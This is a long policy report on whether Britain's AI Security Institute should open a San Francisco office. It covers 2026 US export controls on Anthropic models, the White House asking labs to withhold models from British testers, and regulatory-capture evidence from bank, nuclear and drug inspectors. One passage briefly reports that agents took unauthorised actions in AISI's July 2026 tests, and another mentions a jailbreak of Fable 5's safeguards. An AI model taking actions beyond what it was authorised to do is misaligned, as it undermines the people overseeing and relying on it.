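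Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The administration called the order a national security measure unrelated to that quarrel, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Ball was astonished that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models.

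Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for an exemption from the controls. His government lobbied through the weekend, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

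Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future model releases. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

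Britain regained access through a settlement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, with no visible concession to London. AISI had tested the disputed safeguards, so it could have given an informed opinion on how serious the jailbreak was, but the order barred its British staff from using the model to check.

### Control over who gets new models

The administration similarly asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

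In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the US government was deciding which organisations could have the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these partners themselves. One of the sources expected future releases to need explicit approval for each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme for government and industry to find and fix security flaws together.

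A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies decided the timing and scope. Both accounts appear in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. They may conflict less than they seem to, because a company that had just lost its best models for 18 days might treat a White House request as an instruction, even if no law required it to agree.

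### The request to hold models back from AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times called this the first time a lab had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That seems to conflict with events in 2024, when most of the big developers reportedly failed to provide the early access they had promised. British officials feared that American labs were turning protectionist to stay in line with the administration. Some in Britain worried that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

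AISI kept some of its access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September, and the British government cited this test when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The same day, Trump met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, at the United Nations in New York. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

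The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

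The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not fixed them, and a government might reasonably want to fix its own first. But AISI is a small and careful group of testers in an allied government, so keeping a model from it does little to reduce the risk of an attack. It also deprives the United States of a second opinion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

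The official's description of the policy also does not explain everything, because a rule that Americans go first had not always kept the British out. AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The order of testing matters most when time is short. If the American review takes three weeks and the company releases the model the next day, AISI loses its chance to test before release, even though nobody forbade it.

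### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that labs could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work.

This was 17 days after Politico's report and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. AISI's trouble with Anthropic had begun before the report. Some later accounts say that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House's request. That can be right only if officials made the request, or a similar one, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. Anthropic has not explained its decision.

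According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Butcher, the Reuters story and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) do not mention a San Francisco office, possibly because AISI probably did not have one by then.

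Narayan's lobbying may not have been the only cause. The White House had asked for a delay until it had reviewed the models itself, and it may have finished that review. Trump's views on AI were also shifting. Two days before the Telegraph's report, his new AI task force said developers had to report security incidents involving their models. Burnham had also met Trump in person less than three weeks earlier, though it is not known whether they discussed AISI.

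Ministers and leaders seem to have decided the matter, whatever the mix of causes. None of the reports describes technical staff on either side changing anyone's mind.

### Why an address in San Francisco would not have helped

A government can restrict access to a model based on the user's location, the user's nationality, or who owns the model. An office in San Francisco avoids only restrictions based on location. If the United States banned labs from sending a model abroad but let anyone in the country use it, a British tester in California could keep working while colleagues in London had no access.

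Lutnick's order in June 2026 depended on nationality and relied partly on the deemed export rule in American export law. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a British visitor, the law treats this as an export to Britain.

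The Commerce Department used the rule in its June order, which covered release of the models to a foreign person within the United States, according to Cyber Security News (2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

Hiring Americans would probably not have solved the problem. American export regulations define a "foreign person" to include organisations as well as individuals, and specifically foreign governments and their agencies. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but if they worked for AISI, a lab that gave them a model for their work would be giving it to the British government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the June order as blocking foreign governments as well as companies and individuals.

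Export specialists told Reuters that the order was legally weak because people use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. No court ruled on the order's legality before Lutnick lifted the controls. A ruling against the Commerce Department would have helped testers in London as much as testers in California.

In September, the White House asked American companies to let the American government test first, ahead of foreign testers. The request used no export order and, as far as is known, no legal power. It depended instead on the nationality of the companies and the testers.

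| Measure in 2026 | Who could have the models | Effect on a British tester in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | No foreign national, anywhere | Same as in London |
| Partial release of 26 June | Selected American organisations | Same as in London |
| Request reported on 24 September | The American government first | Same as in London |

Britain could have offered to test new models in an American building, on American computers and under American supervision. That would have addressed a worry about leaks, but not the reason officials gave in September, which was to fix American systems before partners saw the models. It also would not have satisfied an order based on nationality.

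### Whether Washington would be a better place

Officials in Washington restricted AISI's access, at the Commerce Department in June and at the Office of the National Cyber Director in September. Reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) were reportedly among those who raised concerns in June. Even Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, had to negotiate in Washington, where its staff met Commerce Department officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, three days after the June order.

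If the purpose is to cooperate with the American government, there is a good case for putting AISI's people in Washington, near CAISI's staff there. Britain already has an embassy in the city, so it would not need to set up a separate office. It could post a few experienced testers from London who already have British security clearance, which would avoid the vetting problem that a locally hired team in California would face.

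Time zones also make it easier for London to work with Washington than with San Francisco. If everyone works from nine to five, London shares three working hours a day with Washington and none with San Francisco.

A technical expert at the embassy could explain technical matters to US officials in ways that diplomats can't. In June, someone who had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for AISI could have told the Commerce Department what the reported jailbreak did and how it compared with weaknesses in other models. Officials might not have listened, since they did not at first accept much the same argument from Anthropic. But AISI, unlike Anthropic, had no commercial interest in the answer.

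A post at the embassy in Washington would do little to help with hiring or contact with the labs, the other two purposes ministers gave in 2024.

Being in Washington does not guarantee influence. Britain had an embassy there throughout June, and Starmer was due to meet Trump at the G7 summit that week, yet the administration still refused an exemption. Britain also has close ties to the NSA. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps AISI with its tests, is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart and its partner since the 1940s. If those connections could not win an exemption, two or three AI specialists probably could not have either, though they might have given London earlier warning and a better idea of what worried the Americans.

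Washington still looks like the better site for this purpose. A trial would cost little, because Britain could send one or two people for a year and bring them home if they learned nothing useful.

### What an office could add in calmer times

A San Francisco office would have been most useful for everyday work, when relations between the governments were not in crisis. A British team could now build tests alongside the staff of CAISI's downtown office.

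The Americans might welcome British help, since CAISI has had difficulty hiring and AISI has greater capacity, if Brundage is right. American officials who had come to rely on British testers might also argue against cutting them off. That is probably the best remaining diplomatic argument for an office, though it assumes that the White House consults CAISI before it acts. None of the reports on the June order or the September request describes CAISI as having a role in either decision.

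The same team would have been very vulnerable when relations worsened. British testers in San Francisco could not have used Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for 18 days in June, even while working beside CAISI staff. They could still have tested older or open-weight models, but their colleagues in London could have done that too.

An office might even have made American suspicion worse. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, according to The Next Web. McBride thinks that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years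 is "unserious". AISI has had access to an important new model since then, so that may be too pessimistic. But a foreign government's testing office a few streets from OpenAI would be an easy target for anyone who shared Trump's suspicion.

The host government would also have a say in whether the office stayed open. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a country needs the host's express consent to open an embassy office outside the capital, and the convention on consulates has a similar rule. Staff sent from Britain would need American visas. In the September dispute, the White House could only ask the labs to withhold models, but if Britain had had an office in San Francisco, the White House could also have threatened the office.

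## Whether closeness makes an overseer better informed or more lenient

Washington could influence a British office in San Francisco by threatening to close it. The labs could influence it without making threats, because its staff would need OpenAI and Anthropic to give them models, would meet the companies' engineers socially, and might hope to work at one of the labs one day. This risk is called regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have dealt with it for decades. Their experience is also the best available evidence for the opposite possibility, that an overseer close to a firm catches problems a distant one would miss.

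### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised interest group, usually the industry they regulate. Even without a bribe, an official may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, need its information, or have gradually come to see things as its staff do.

AISI's testers can already hope for a lab job in London, where Anthropic and OpenAI offer far higher salaries than AISI pays. More such employers would be nearby in San Francisco, so the prospect of a lab job would be somewhat more tempting there. That prospect does not always make testers lenient, because labs hire people who are good at finding flaws, and a serious discovery could help a tester get a job. The risk of leniency is greater when testers write up their discoveries for the public, since a lab may value a finding but dislike the publicity.

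AISI depends on the labs for information wherever its staff work, because the labs can stop sending it models. The EU faces a milder version of the problem. *Captured by financial institutions?* (Mosk, 2021) shows that financial firms have substantial access to European Commission policymakers, who may gain expertise from the meetings but may also adopt the firms' views. An office in San Francisco would increase AISI's dependence in one respect, because Britain would have paid for premises that were useful only while the labs cooperated, and managers would therefore have more to lose from a dispute.

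Social contact is the route that an office would strengthen most, since informal conversation with lab staff was part of its purpose. *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) summarises the legal scholar James Kwak's view that this influence is strongest when officials resemble the industry's people and share their social circles, when the issues are technically complex, and when the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can believe in. These conditions fit AI labs at least as well as they fit banks.

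London staff could also be lenient, because AISI has hired senior researchers from the labs. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) describe the same trade-off among bankers who become supervisors. These supervisors know how the business works, but their old ties may make them lenient.

### What banks did when their supervisors moved away

Two groups of economists have studied American banks whose local supervisory office closed, leaving a more distant office in charge. The banks should have become safer after the closure if familiarity had made the old supervisors lenient, but taken more risk if closeness had mainly helped those supervisors spot problems.

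In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks from Washington and more than 60 field offices. They used the agency's old internal telephone directories to work out when each office opened and closed between 1984 and 2014. They compared banks that lost their office with other banks in the same metropolitan area.

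The banks that lost their office took more risk. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), the economists' summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that these banks' ratio of core capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) to total assets fell by 3.7% relative to the other banks. A ratio of 8% would have dropped to about 7.7%. The affected banks also raised their dividends by 10% more than the others, and more of them failed two to three years later.

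An earlier version of the study, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), includes several checks. Banks became safer by a similar amount when an office opened nearby. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, did not change when an office closed. The effect was as large in later years as in earlier ones, despite large improvements in information technology. This counts against the idea that remote work has made local offices unnecessary, but the data end before video meetings became routine.

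The evidence that distance caused the change is weaker. In the strictest comparisons in the 2017 version, a longer drive to the supervisor had a clear effect on only one size group of banks.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found a similar result in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, which covers closures by all three federal bank supervisors between 2002 and 2013. They compared small community banks that lost their supervisor's office with others in the same county that had a different supervisor. The affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier loans such as commercial property loans. Their overall risk rose by 19–32% of the average, and those that had lost the office before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail in it. The banks' condition did not predict the closures, so the supervisors do not seem to have been abandoning banks already in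 trouble.

On average, then, having supervisors nearby did more good than harm. But both groups measured the net effect, so some capture may still have occurred. According to Lim and colleagues, the OCC warned in 2013 that examiners who stayed with one bank for many years could become too familiar with its middle managers. In the 2017 version of the OCC study, the banks that had dealt longest with an office changed least when it closed. Perhaps those supervisors had already become more lenient, although the economists report the result only as evidence that lost relationships do not explain their main finding.

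These findings apply only partly to AISI. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank and can make it hold more capital. Lim and colleagues found that after a supervisor's office closed, nearby banks set aside less money for bad loans and did so later, which suggests that the supervisors had been making them set aside enough on time. AISI could learn as much about a lab as examiners learn about a bank and still be unable to make the lab change anything.

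An overseer does not need legal power to give advice. After a closure, the affected banks earned less for the risks they took, and Lim and colleagues think this is partly because the banks had lost useful advice from their supervisors. AISI already helps labs in a similar way when it explains how it broke a safeguard. But OpenAI may need such help less than a small bank does, because it has many specialists of its own and a small bank may have none.

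### What supervisors report about themselves

The labs are more like Wall Street's largest banks than like community banks. After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review what had gone wrong. One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in", according to CU Times (2014). The 2009 review became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a former employee who said the New York Fed had fired her for following the review's recommendations. The New York Fed denied this.

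Beim's interviews are evidence of what insiders believed, but they do not show whether supervisors based further away would have been tougher. If the supervisor's impression was right, though, a rule that moves people after several years moves them much too late.

Veltrop and de Haan, who both worked at the Dutch central bank, tried to measure the psychology of capture. They ran an anonymous survey of 254 supervisors at the bank and at the country's financial markets authority. The supervisors rated how far they agreed, for example, that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, or that they said "we" when talking about the sector. They also rated their own performance as they thought their boss would.

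Veltrop and de Haan found that supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, and that those who identified with it more reported slightly worse performance. For a typical difference in identification, performance differed by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how strongly people identified with their own profession. Without those adjustments, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers measured performance by asking supervisors whether they completed their duties, not whether they were strict with banks.

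The survey is therefore weak evidence that identifying with an industry makes supervisors lenient. It offers some support for encouraging staff to identify with being supervisors, because the link between identifying with the industry and worse performance disappeared among those who strongly did so. For AISI, the survey is more relevant to hiring from the labs than to where staff work, since Veltrop and de Haan did not study location.

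### Inspectors at nuclear plants

In 1977, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered basing inspectors near nuclear plants but not inside them, an arrangement similar to the San Francisco plan. Its staff compared this with four other arrangements and recommended inspectors who worked full time on site instead, and the commission agreed (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*).

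Every American nuclear plant now has at least two of these resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and ask employees about safety concerns. They usually live in the surrounding community.

Congress worried early on that inspectors in constant contact with a plant's staff would lose their objectivity. The NRC therefore limited how long an inspector could stay at one plant, but it has repeatedly lengthened that limit. In 1983 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, objected to compulsory moves because they drove out experienced people. It pointed out that an inspector typically needed one to two years to know a plant fully. The last column of the table uses that estimate to show how much of the longest permitted stay remained once an inspector knew the plant.

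| Limit set | Longest stay at one plant | Share of the stay left after learning the plant |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 years | 33–67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | 60–80% |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | – |
| 1988 | 5 years | 60–80% |
| From 1998 | 7 years | 71–86% |
| 2025 | 10 years | 80–90% |

The commission approved the latest change, a ten-year limit, mainly because it still had trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). In June 2026 the NRC applied the same limit to resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants (NRC, 2026).

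Nobody seems to have measured whether these limits kept inspectors objective. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but gave no test of this. In November 1997 junior resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of only 1.4 years and senior ones for 2.1 years. That year 39 inspectors left the programme, more than a fifth of the total. Ordinary turnover probably moved more people than the rule did.

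The NRC also relies on closer supervision. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, issued in 2025, managers should watch each inspector at work on site at least once a year and record their objectivity in an annual review. Managers check whether the inspector verifies what the company says and describes the plant accurately. Each resident inspector also spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Antagonism would matter at AISI if it hired people who had left a lab after a dispute over safety.

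The NRC also discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose any existing relationships. This safeguard would defeat much of the purpose of a San Francisco office, because supporters of the British office hoped to learn from such informal contact. Nuclear inspectors can do without it because the law gives them access to the control room. AISI's staff have no comparable right to enter a lab, so they would need informal contact more and would be more exposed to its effects.

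### What leniency would look like at AISI

AISI cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model, but it could be lenient by softening a report, leaving a bad result unpublished or keeping quiet when a lab refuses access. Outsiders would find any of these harder to detect than a fall in a bank's capital ratio.

There is no known case of AISI changing a finding to please a lab, but some of its early choices were cautious. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it referred to the models by colour and did not identify their makers. It also did not tell the public that most of the big labs had broken their promises of early access; Politico reported that.

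AISI may have had good reasons for this discretion. It was new, its methods were still developing, and it may have thought that embarrassing the labs would end its access before it had learned much. Wanting to keep access is sensible, but it is also what leads an overseer that depends on a company to keep quiet.

Some of the pressure to be lenient comes from AISI's own government, which has sought investment from Anthropic and treated the labs as possible suppliers while AISI tested their models. AISI's staff are civil servants, so they could feel pressure not to upset these companies even without meeting their engineers. This conflict would exist whether AISI opened an office abroad or kept all its staff in London.

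AISI has since published findings that could embarrass the labs, such as the agents' unauthorised actions in its July 2026 tests, and it named the models involved. These findings are better evidence of independence than its reports of high hacking scores, which can also advertise a model's power. But published criticism does not show how much AISI has left out.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI within two months of those tests. No report connects the two events, and White House pressure is a more likely explanation. Still, testers may soften a report if they think criticism might lose them access to the next model, even if no lab has ever threatened them.

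### Safeguards and what they cost

A waiting period before staff can join a lab would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but it would also make AISI less attractive to the people it most wants to hire. If AISI paid a researcher on £110,000 to stay away from the labs for six months, the salary alone would cost £55,000. The rule might also be hard to enforce in San Francisco, because California is hostile to clauses that restrict where people work next. AISI could instead require staff to disclose job talks with a lab and stop working on that lab's models, although losing even one tester would strain a team of five or six.

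Veltrop and de Haan doubt that waiting periods help, because supervisors in their survey who had worked in finance still identified with it. But they did not examine the influence of a possible future job in the industry, which a waiting period for departing supervisors is meant to reduce.

Rotating staff is difficult for an office set up to hire people who won't leave the Bay Area. AISI could not move them to London after three years without losing many of them. It could move them between labs, for example from testing OpenAI's models to testing Anthropic's after two years. But the team is so small that each move would take away much of what it knew about a lab.

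Veltrop and de Haan are sceptical of rotation too, because they say supervisors did not identify more with finance the longer they served. But their regression results show a small increase in identification with length of service, so the evidence against rotation is weaker than they suggest. They also measured years at the agency, not years spent dealing with one firm.

Strengthening the testers' loyalty to their own profession would be cheaper, and Veltrop and de Haan prefer this approach. They suggest training courses and professional groups for supervisors. AISI could also bring San Francisco staff to London regularly to work on models from labs they do not normally deal with, much as nuclear inspectors visit another plant. The two trips a year in the earlier costing would be enough. The survey evidence is thin, but little would be lost if the approach failed.

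Publication rights would deal more directly with softened or missing reports. Before testing began, AISI and the lab could agree on a date by which AISI would publish a summary, and on what the lab could remove. AISI would also say when the lab had removed something, as METR did in its report on Anthropic. If AISI published the list of tested models that MPs asked for in 2024, along with how many days it was given to test each one, readers could see refusals even when AISI chose not to complain. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker. Labs might also respond by giving AISI less access, which they have no duty to provide, so AISI would have to decide how much access it was willing to lose.

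The last safeguard is to have the team in San Francisco gather evidence while people in London decide what it means. Managers at the NRC similarly oversee decisions about how serious an inspector's findings are. Specialist teams from its regional offices also inspect the plants, although the NRC is now making some of those visits smaller and less frequent. At AISI, someone who had never met the lab's engineers could read the test records and write the conclusions. This would slow the work down, and the people in London might still have friends at the labs from earlier jobs.

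Officials in London could also miss what the local team had understood. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the OCC's headquarters could see banks' capital ratios in their regular reports, yet the ratios still fell after local offices closed. Having the figures in Washington did not replace having someone nearby who knew the bank. If officials in London had the final say over AISI's reports, they would need to record any disagreement from San Francisco and explain why they had overruled the people who had worked with the lab.

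## What other governments' offices abroad have achieved

The bank and nuclear supervisors in those studies worked in their own country and could rely on its laws, but a British office in San Francisco could not. The closest precedents are offices that governments have kept abroad for other purposes: a Danish ambassador to the technology industry, a European Union office in San Francisco, and American drug inspectors living in China and India.

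### Other AI safety institutes have stayed at home

Britain seems to be the only country that has announced an overseas office for its AI safety institute. It is fairly certain that Australia and South Korea have not, since their governments have described how they work with the labs, but less certain that Japan, Singapore and Canada have not. France and India built their institutes as networks of domestic research bodies, so a foreign branch is unlikely but possible.

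Cost is probably one reason. The Centre for Future Generations puts the American institute's budget for 2024/25 at only $10 million, whereas AISI started with £100 million. An institute with a few million would struggle to staff one site, let alone a second.

Institutes sign agreements with the labs instead. Japan's institute signed one with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). They agreed to exchange views on testing methods and explore working together on benchmarks and cyber security. This is much less than AISI obtained in November, when it got an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

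South Korea's institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026. The Anthropic agreement covers safety tests of models and agents and grew out of a meeting between the Korean science minister and Dario Amodei at a summit in India, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic had opened an office in Seoul the day before the agreement, and already had offices in Japan, India and Australia. The lab had come to the government's own country, much as labs are coming to London. But Anthropic put a technology executive in charge of the Seoul office and promoted it with events for start-ups, so Korean testers would probably still have to ask staff in California about anything unreleased.

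Australia also works with the labs through memorandums. It has joined other countries in testing whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud, according to *AI safety science* from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia should bargain harder, offering gallium, a metal needed for some chips, and land and energy for data centres in return for firm promises of access to American models. A government that can make such an offer has less need for an office near the labs.

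### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a technology ambassador, and it based him in Palo Alto, Silicon Valley. The ambassador, Casper Klynge, was a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo, Darfur and Afghanistan. He argued that the top Californian firms carried more weight in the world than many countries, according to the Reuters story *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (Fortune, 2017). His office also had staff in Copenhagen and Beijing.

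One of Klynge's aims was similar to the British one. He wanted to give Danish policymakers early warning of what the companies were about to do, according to GovInsider's *Meet the world's first Tech Ambassador*. His example was Uber, which had entered a market that was not ready for it.

Living nearby did not guarantee Klynge access to companies. After eight months he said that some had been "very, very difficult to get access to", as quoted in the Mountain View Voice's *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018). They were not used to being approached by an ambassador, and he met indifference even though he had taken care not to behave like a regulator. He had since become more confrontational. He also saw "big, big differences" between firms. He would not name the difficult ones, but he praised Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as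 accessible.

In October 2019, Klynge was still saying that his team had had to work out for itself how to "penetrate the tech companies" for a strategic political discussion (VentureBeat, *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy*, 2019). He left the following year to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. Microsoft gained the experience and contacts that Denmark had paid for, though nothing suggests that the prospect of such a job affected his work as ambassador.

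Denmark kept the post of tech ambassador, and Anne Marie Engtoft took it over in 2020 after three years at the World Economic Forum, according to CPH Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020). In August 2023 the foreign ministry moved the ambassador to Copenhagen and left a team in California. The ministry said in the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that technology had become a bigger part of foreign policy, above all in the EU, and that it wanted the ambassador closer to Brussels and freer to travel to other regions. Engtoft added that relations with the American companies had matured enough for the team to handle the daily work.

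That could mean the experiment had succeeded, because the companies would now take Denmark seriously without an ambassador. It could also mean that a Danish ambassador had more influence over technology companies in Brussels, where Denmark has a vote on their rules, than in Palo Alto. It is hard to tell which, because almost everything known about the office's results comes from the people who ran it. Denmark settled on a small resident team and regular visits by someone senior.

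### The European Union's office in San Francisco

The EU opened its San Francisco office on 1 September 2022, under the authority of its delegation in Washington. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, announced in *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* that the office would start out in the Irish consulate. The EU therefore did not have to set up its own premises, and Britain's consulate in the city could have housed AISI in the same way.

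Gerard de Graaf, the first head of the EU's San Francisco office, was a senior European Commission official who had worked on two new laws. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other dangers on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms use their market power. A Commission spokesperson said in the World Economic Forum's *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'* (2022) that the office would promote EU digital policies, standards and regulations. Officials also wanted less confrontational relations with the big American firms, according to Digital Watch's *New EU Office to open in San Francisco*.

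The timing was good because the largest platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act from August 2023 and with the Digital Markets Act from March 2024, so their lawyers and engineers had a year or more to question someone who knew the laws from the inside. They had a strong reason to ask, since the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the first law and up to 10% under the second. De Graaf also gave a talk at the IIEA, an Irish institute, whose notice for the event, *Digital Policy Diplomacy*, described the topic as how good relations with the companies could help both laws succeed.

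There is no public assessment of the office's work, so it is unknown whether it helped. According to EEAS, the office marked Europe Day in May 2026 with several days of events, which shows that it was still active but not that it had influence. Explaining the Commission's position to companies also does not ensure that they will agree with it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Both companies had lawyers who understood what the Commission wanted, but the companies disagreed with it.

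The EU office's main task was to explain EU rules to companies, whereas AISI wanted information from them. A company will readily send people to hear about a rule that could cost it billions, but it may not tell the same official about its next product. Now that the Commission can enforce its rules on AI models, the office can offer OpenAI and Anthropic similar explanations, while AISI has no rules to explain.

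### American drug inspectors in China and India

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) offices are by far the best documented of the three. The agency began opening them in late 2008, after scandals over Chinese pet food tainted with melamine and a blood thinner with a contaminated Chinese ingredient, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FDA overseas offices struggle to meet growing import demands*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed them repeatedly since.

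GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) found 42 FDA staff covering China, India, Europe, Latin America and the Middle East. FDA officials and foreign regulators said they had little contact before the offices opened, and that the offices were useful for building relationships. But some staff abroad told GAO they never heard whether the information they sent home was useful. A British team in California that passed on what it heard at seminars could easily have had the same problem.

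Only the offices in China and India had drug investigators, and their main advantage was that they could inspect factories with little or no notice. According to GAO's testimony to Congress in December 2019, FDA officials estimated that investigators flying in from the United States generally gave a factory about 12 weeks' notice. Those living in China or India gave five days at most and sometimes none, and the India office could announce an inspection half an hour beforehand. Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed, 14 saw drawbacks in advance notice, such as giving a factory time to clean up or write new procedures. No data existed to show whether surprise inspections found more problems, and some investigators said that even when a factory had notice, they could catch serious problems in its time-stamped electronic records.

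The offices were too small to make much use of this advantage. In the 2018 fiscal year their investigators took part in 27% of the FDA's drug inspections in China and 10% of those in India, or about 66 in all. The FDA expected each investigator to make 15 inspections a year, which would have come to 240 if all 16 posts that existed in late 2019 had been filled and everyone had met the target.

The FDA could not keep the posts filled:

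| Date | Posts counted | Vacant |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | All staff in the foreign offices | 46% |
| July 2018 | All staff in the foreign offices | 15% |
| November 2019 | Drug investigators in China and India | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| November 2021 | Drug investigators in China and India | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| June 2024 | Drug investigators in China and India | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The improvement between 2016 and 2018 followed a staffing plan, better pay and temporary postings, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2016) and its later updates. It did not last, which GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) attributes to China's lockdowns, which led three people to leave early, and to staff's fear of its national security laws. Other causes were unrelated to China. The offices needed people with experience of foreign inspections, so they recruited from the same limited group as the FDA's US-based teams. Security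 and medical checks took between one year and more than two, and some recruits changed their minds while they waited.

The pandemic was the closest thing to a test of overseeing foreign drug makers without people on the ground. From March to the start of October 2020, the FDA made three foreign drug inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports that FDA staff in China and India later resumed some priority inspections while the FDA was still making only the most urgent ones in most other countries. The FDA temporarily sent extra investigators to China and India so that they would not have to quarantine for each trip.

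By reviewing records remotely and relying on other countries' inspectors, the FDA avoided 50–60% of the visits it would otherwise have made before approving a drug. These methods worked much less well for routine checks on factories already supplying the American market. By the 2022 fiscal year, more than 80% of the routine inspections the FDA planned were at factories it had never inspected or had not visited for five years, up from 30% two years earlier.

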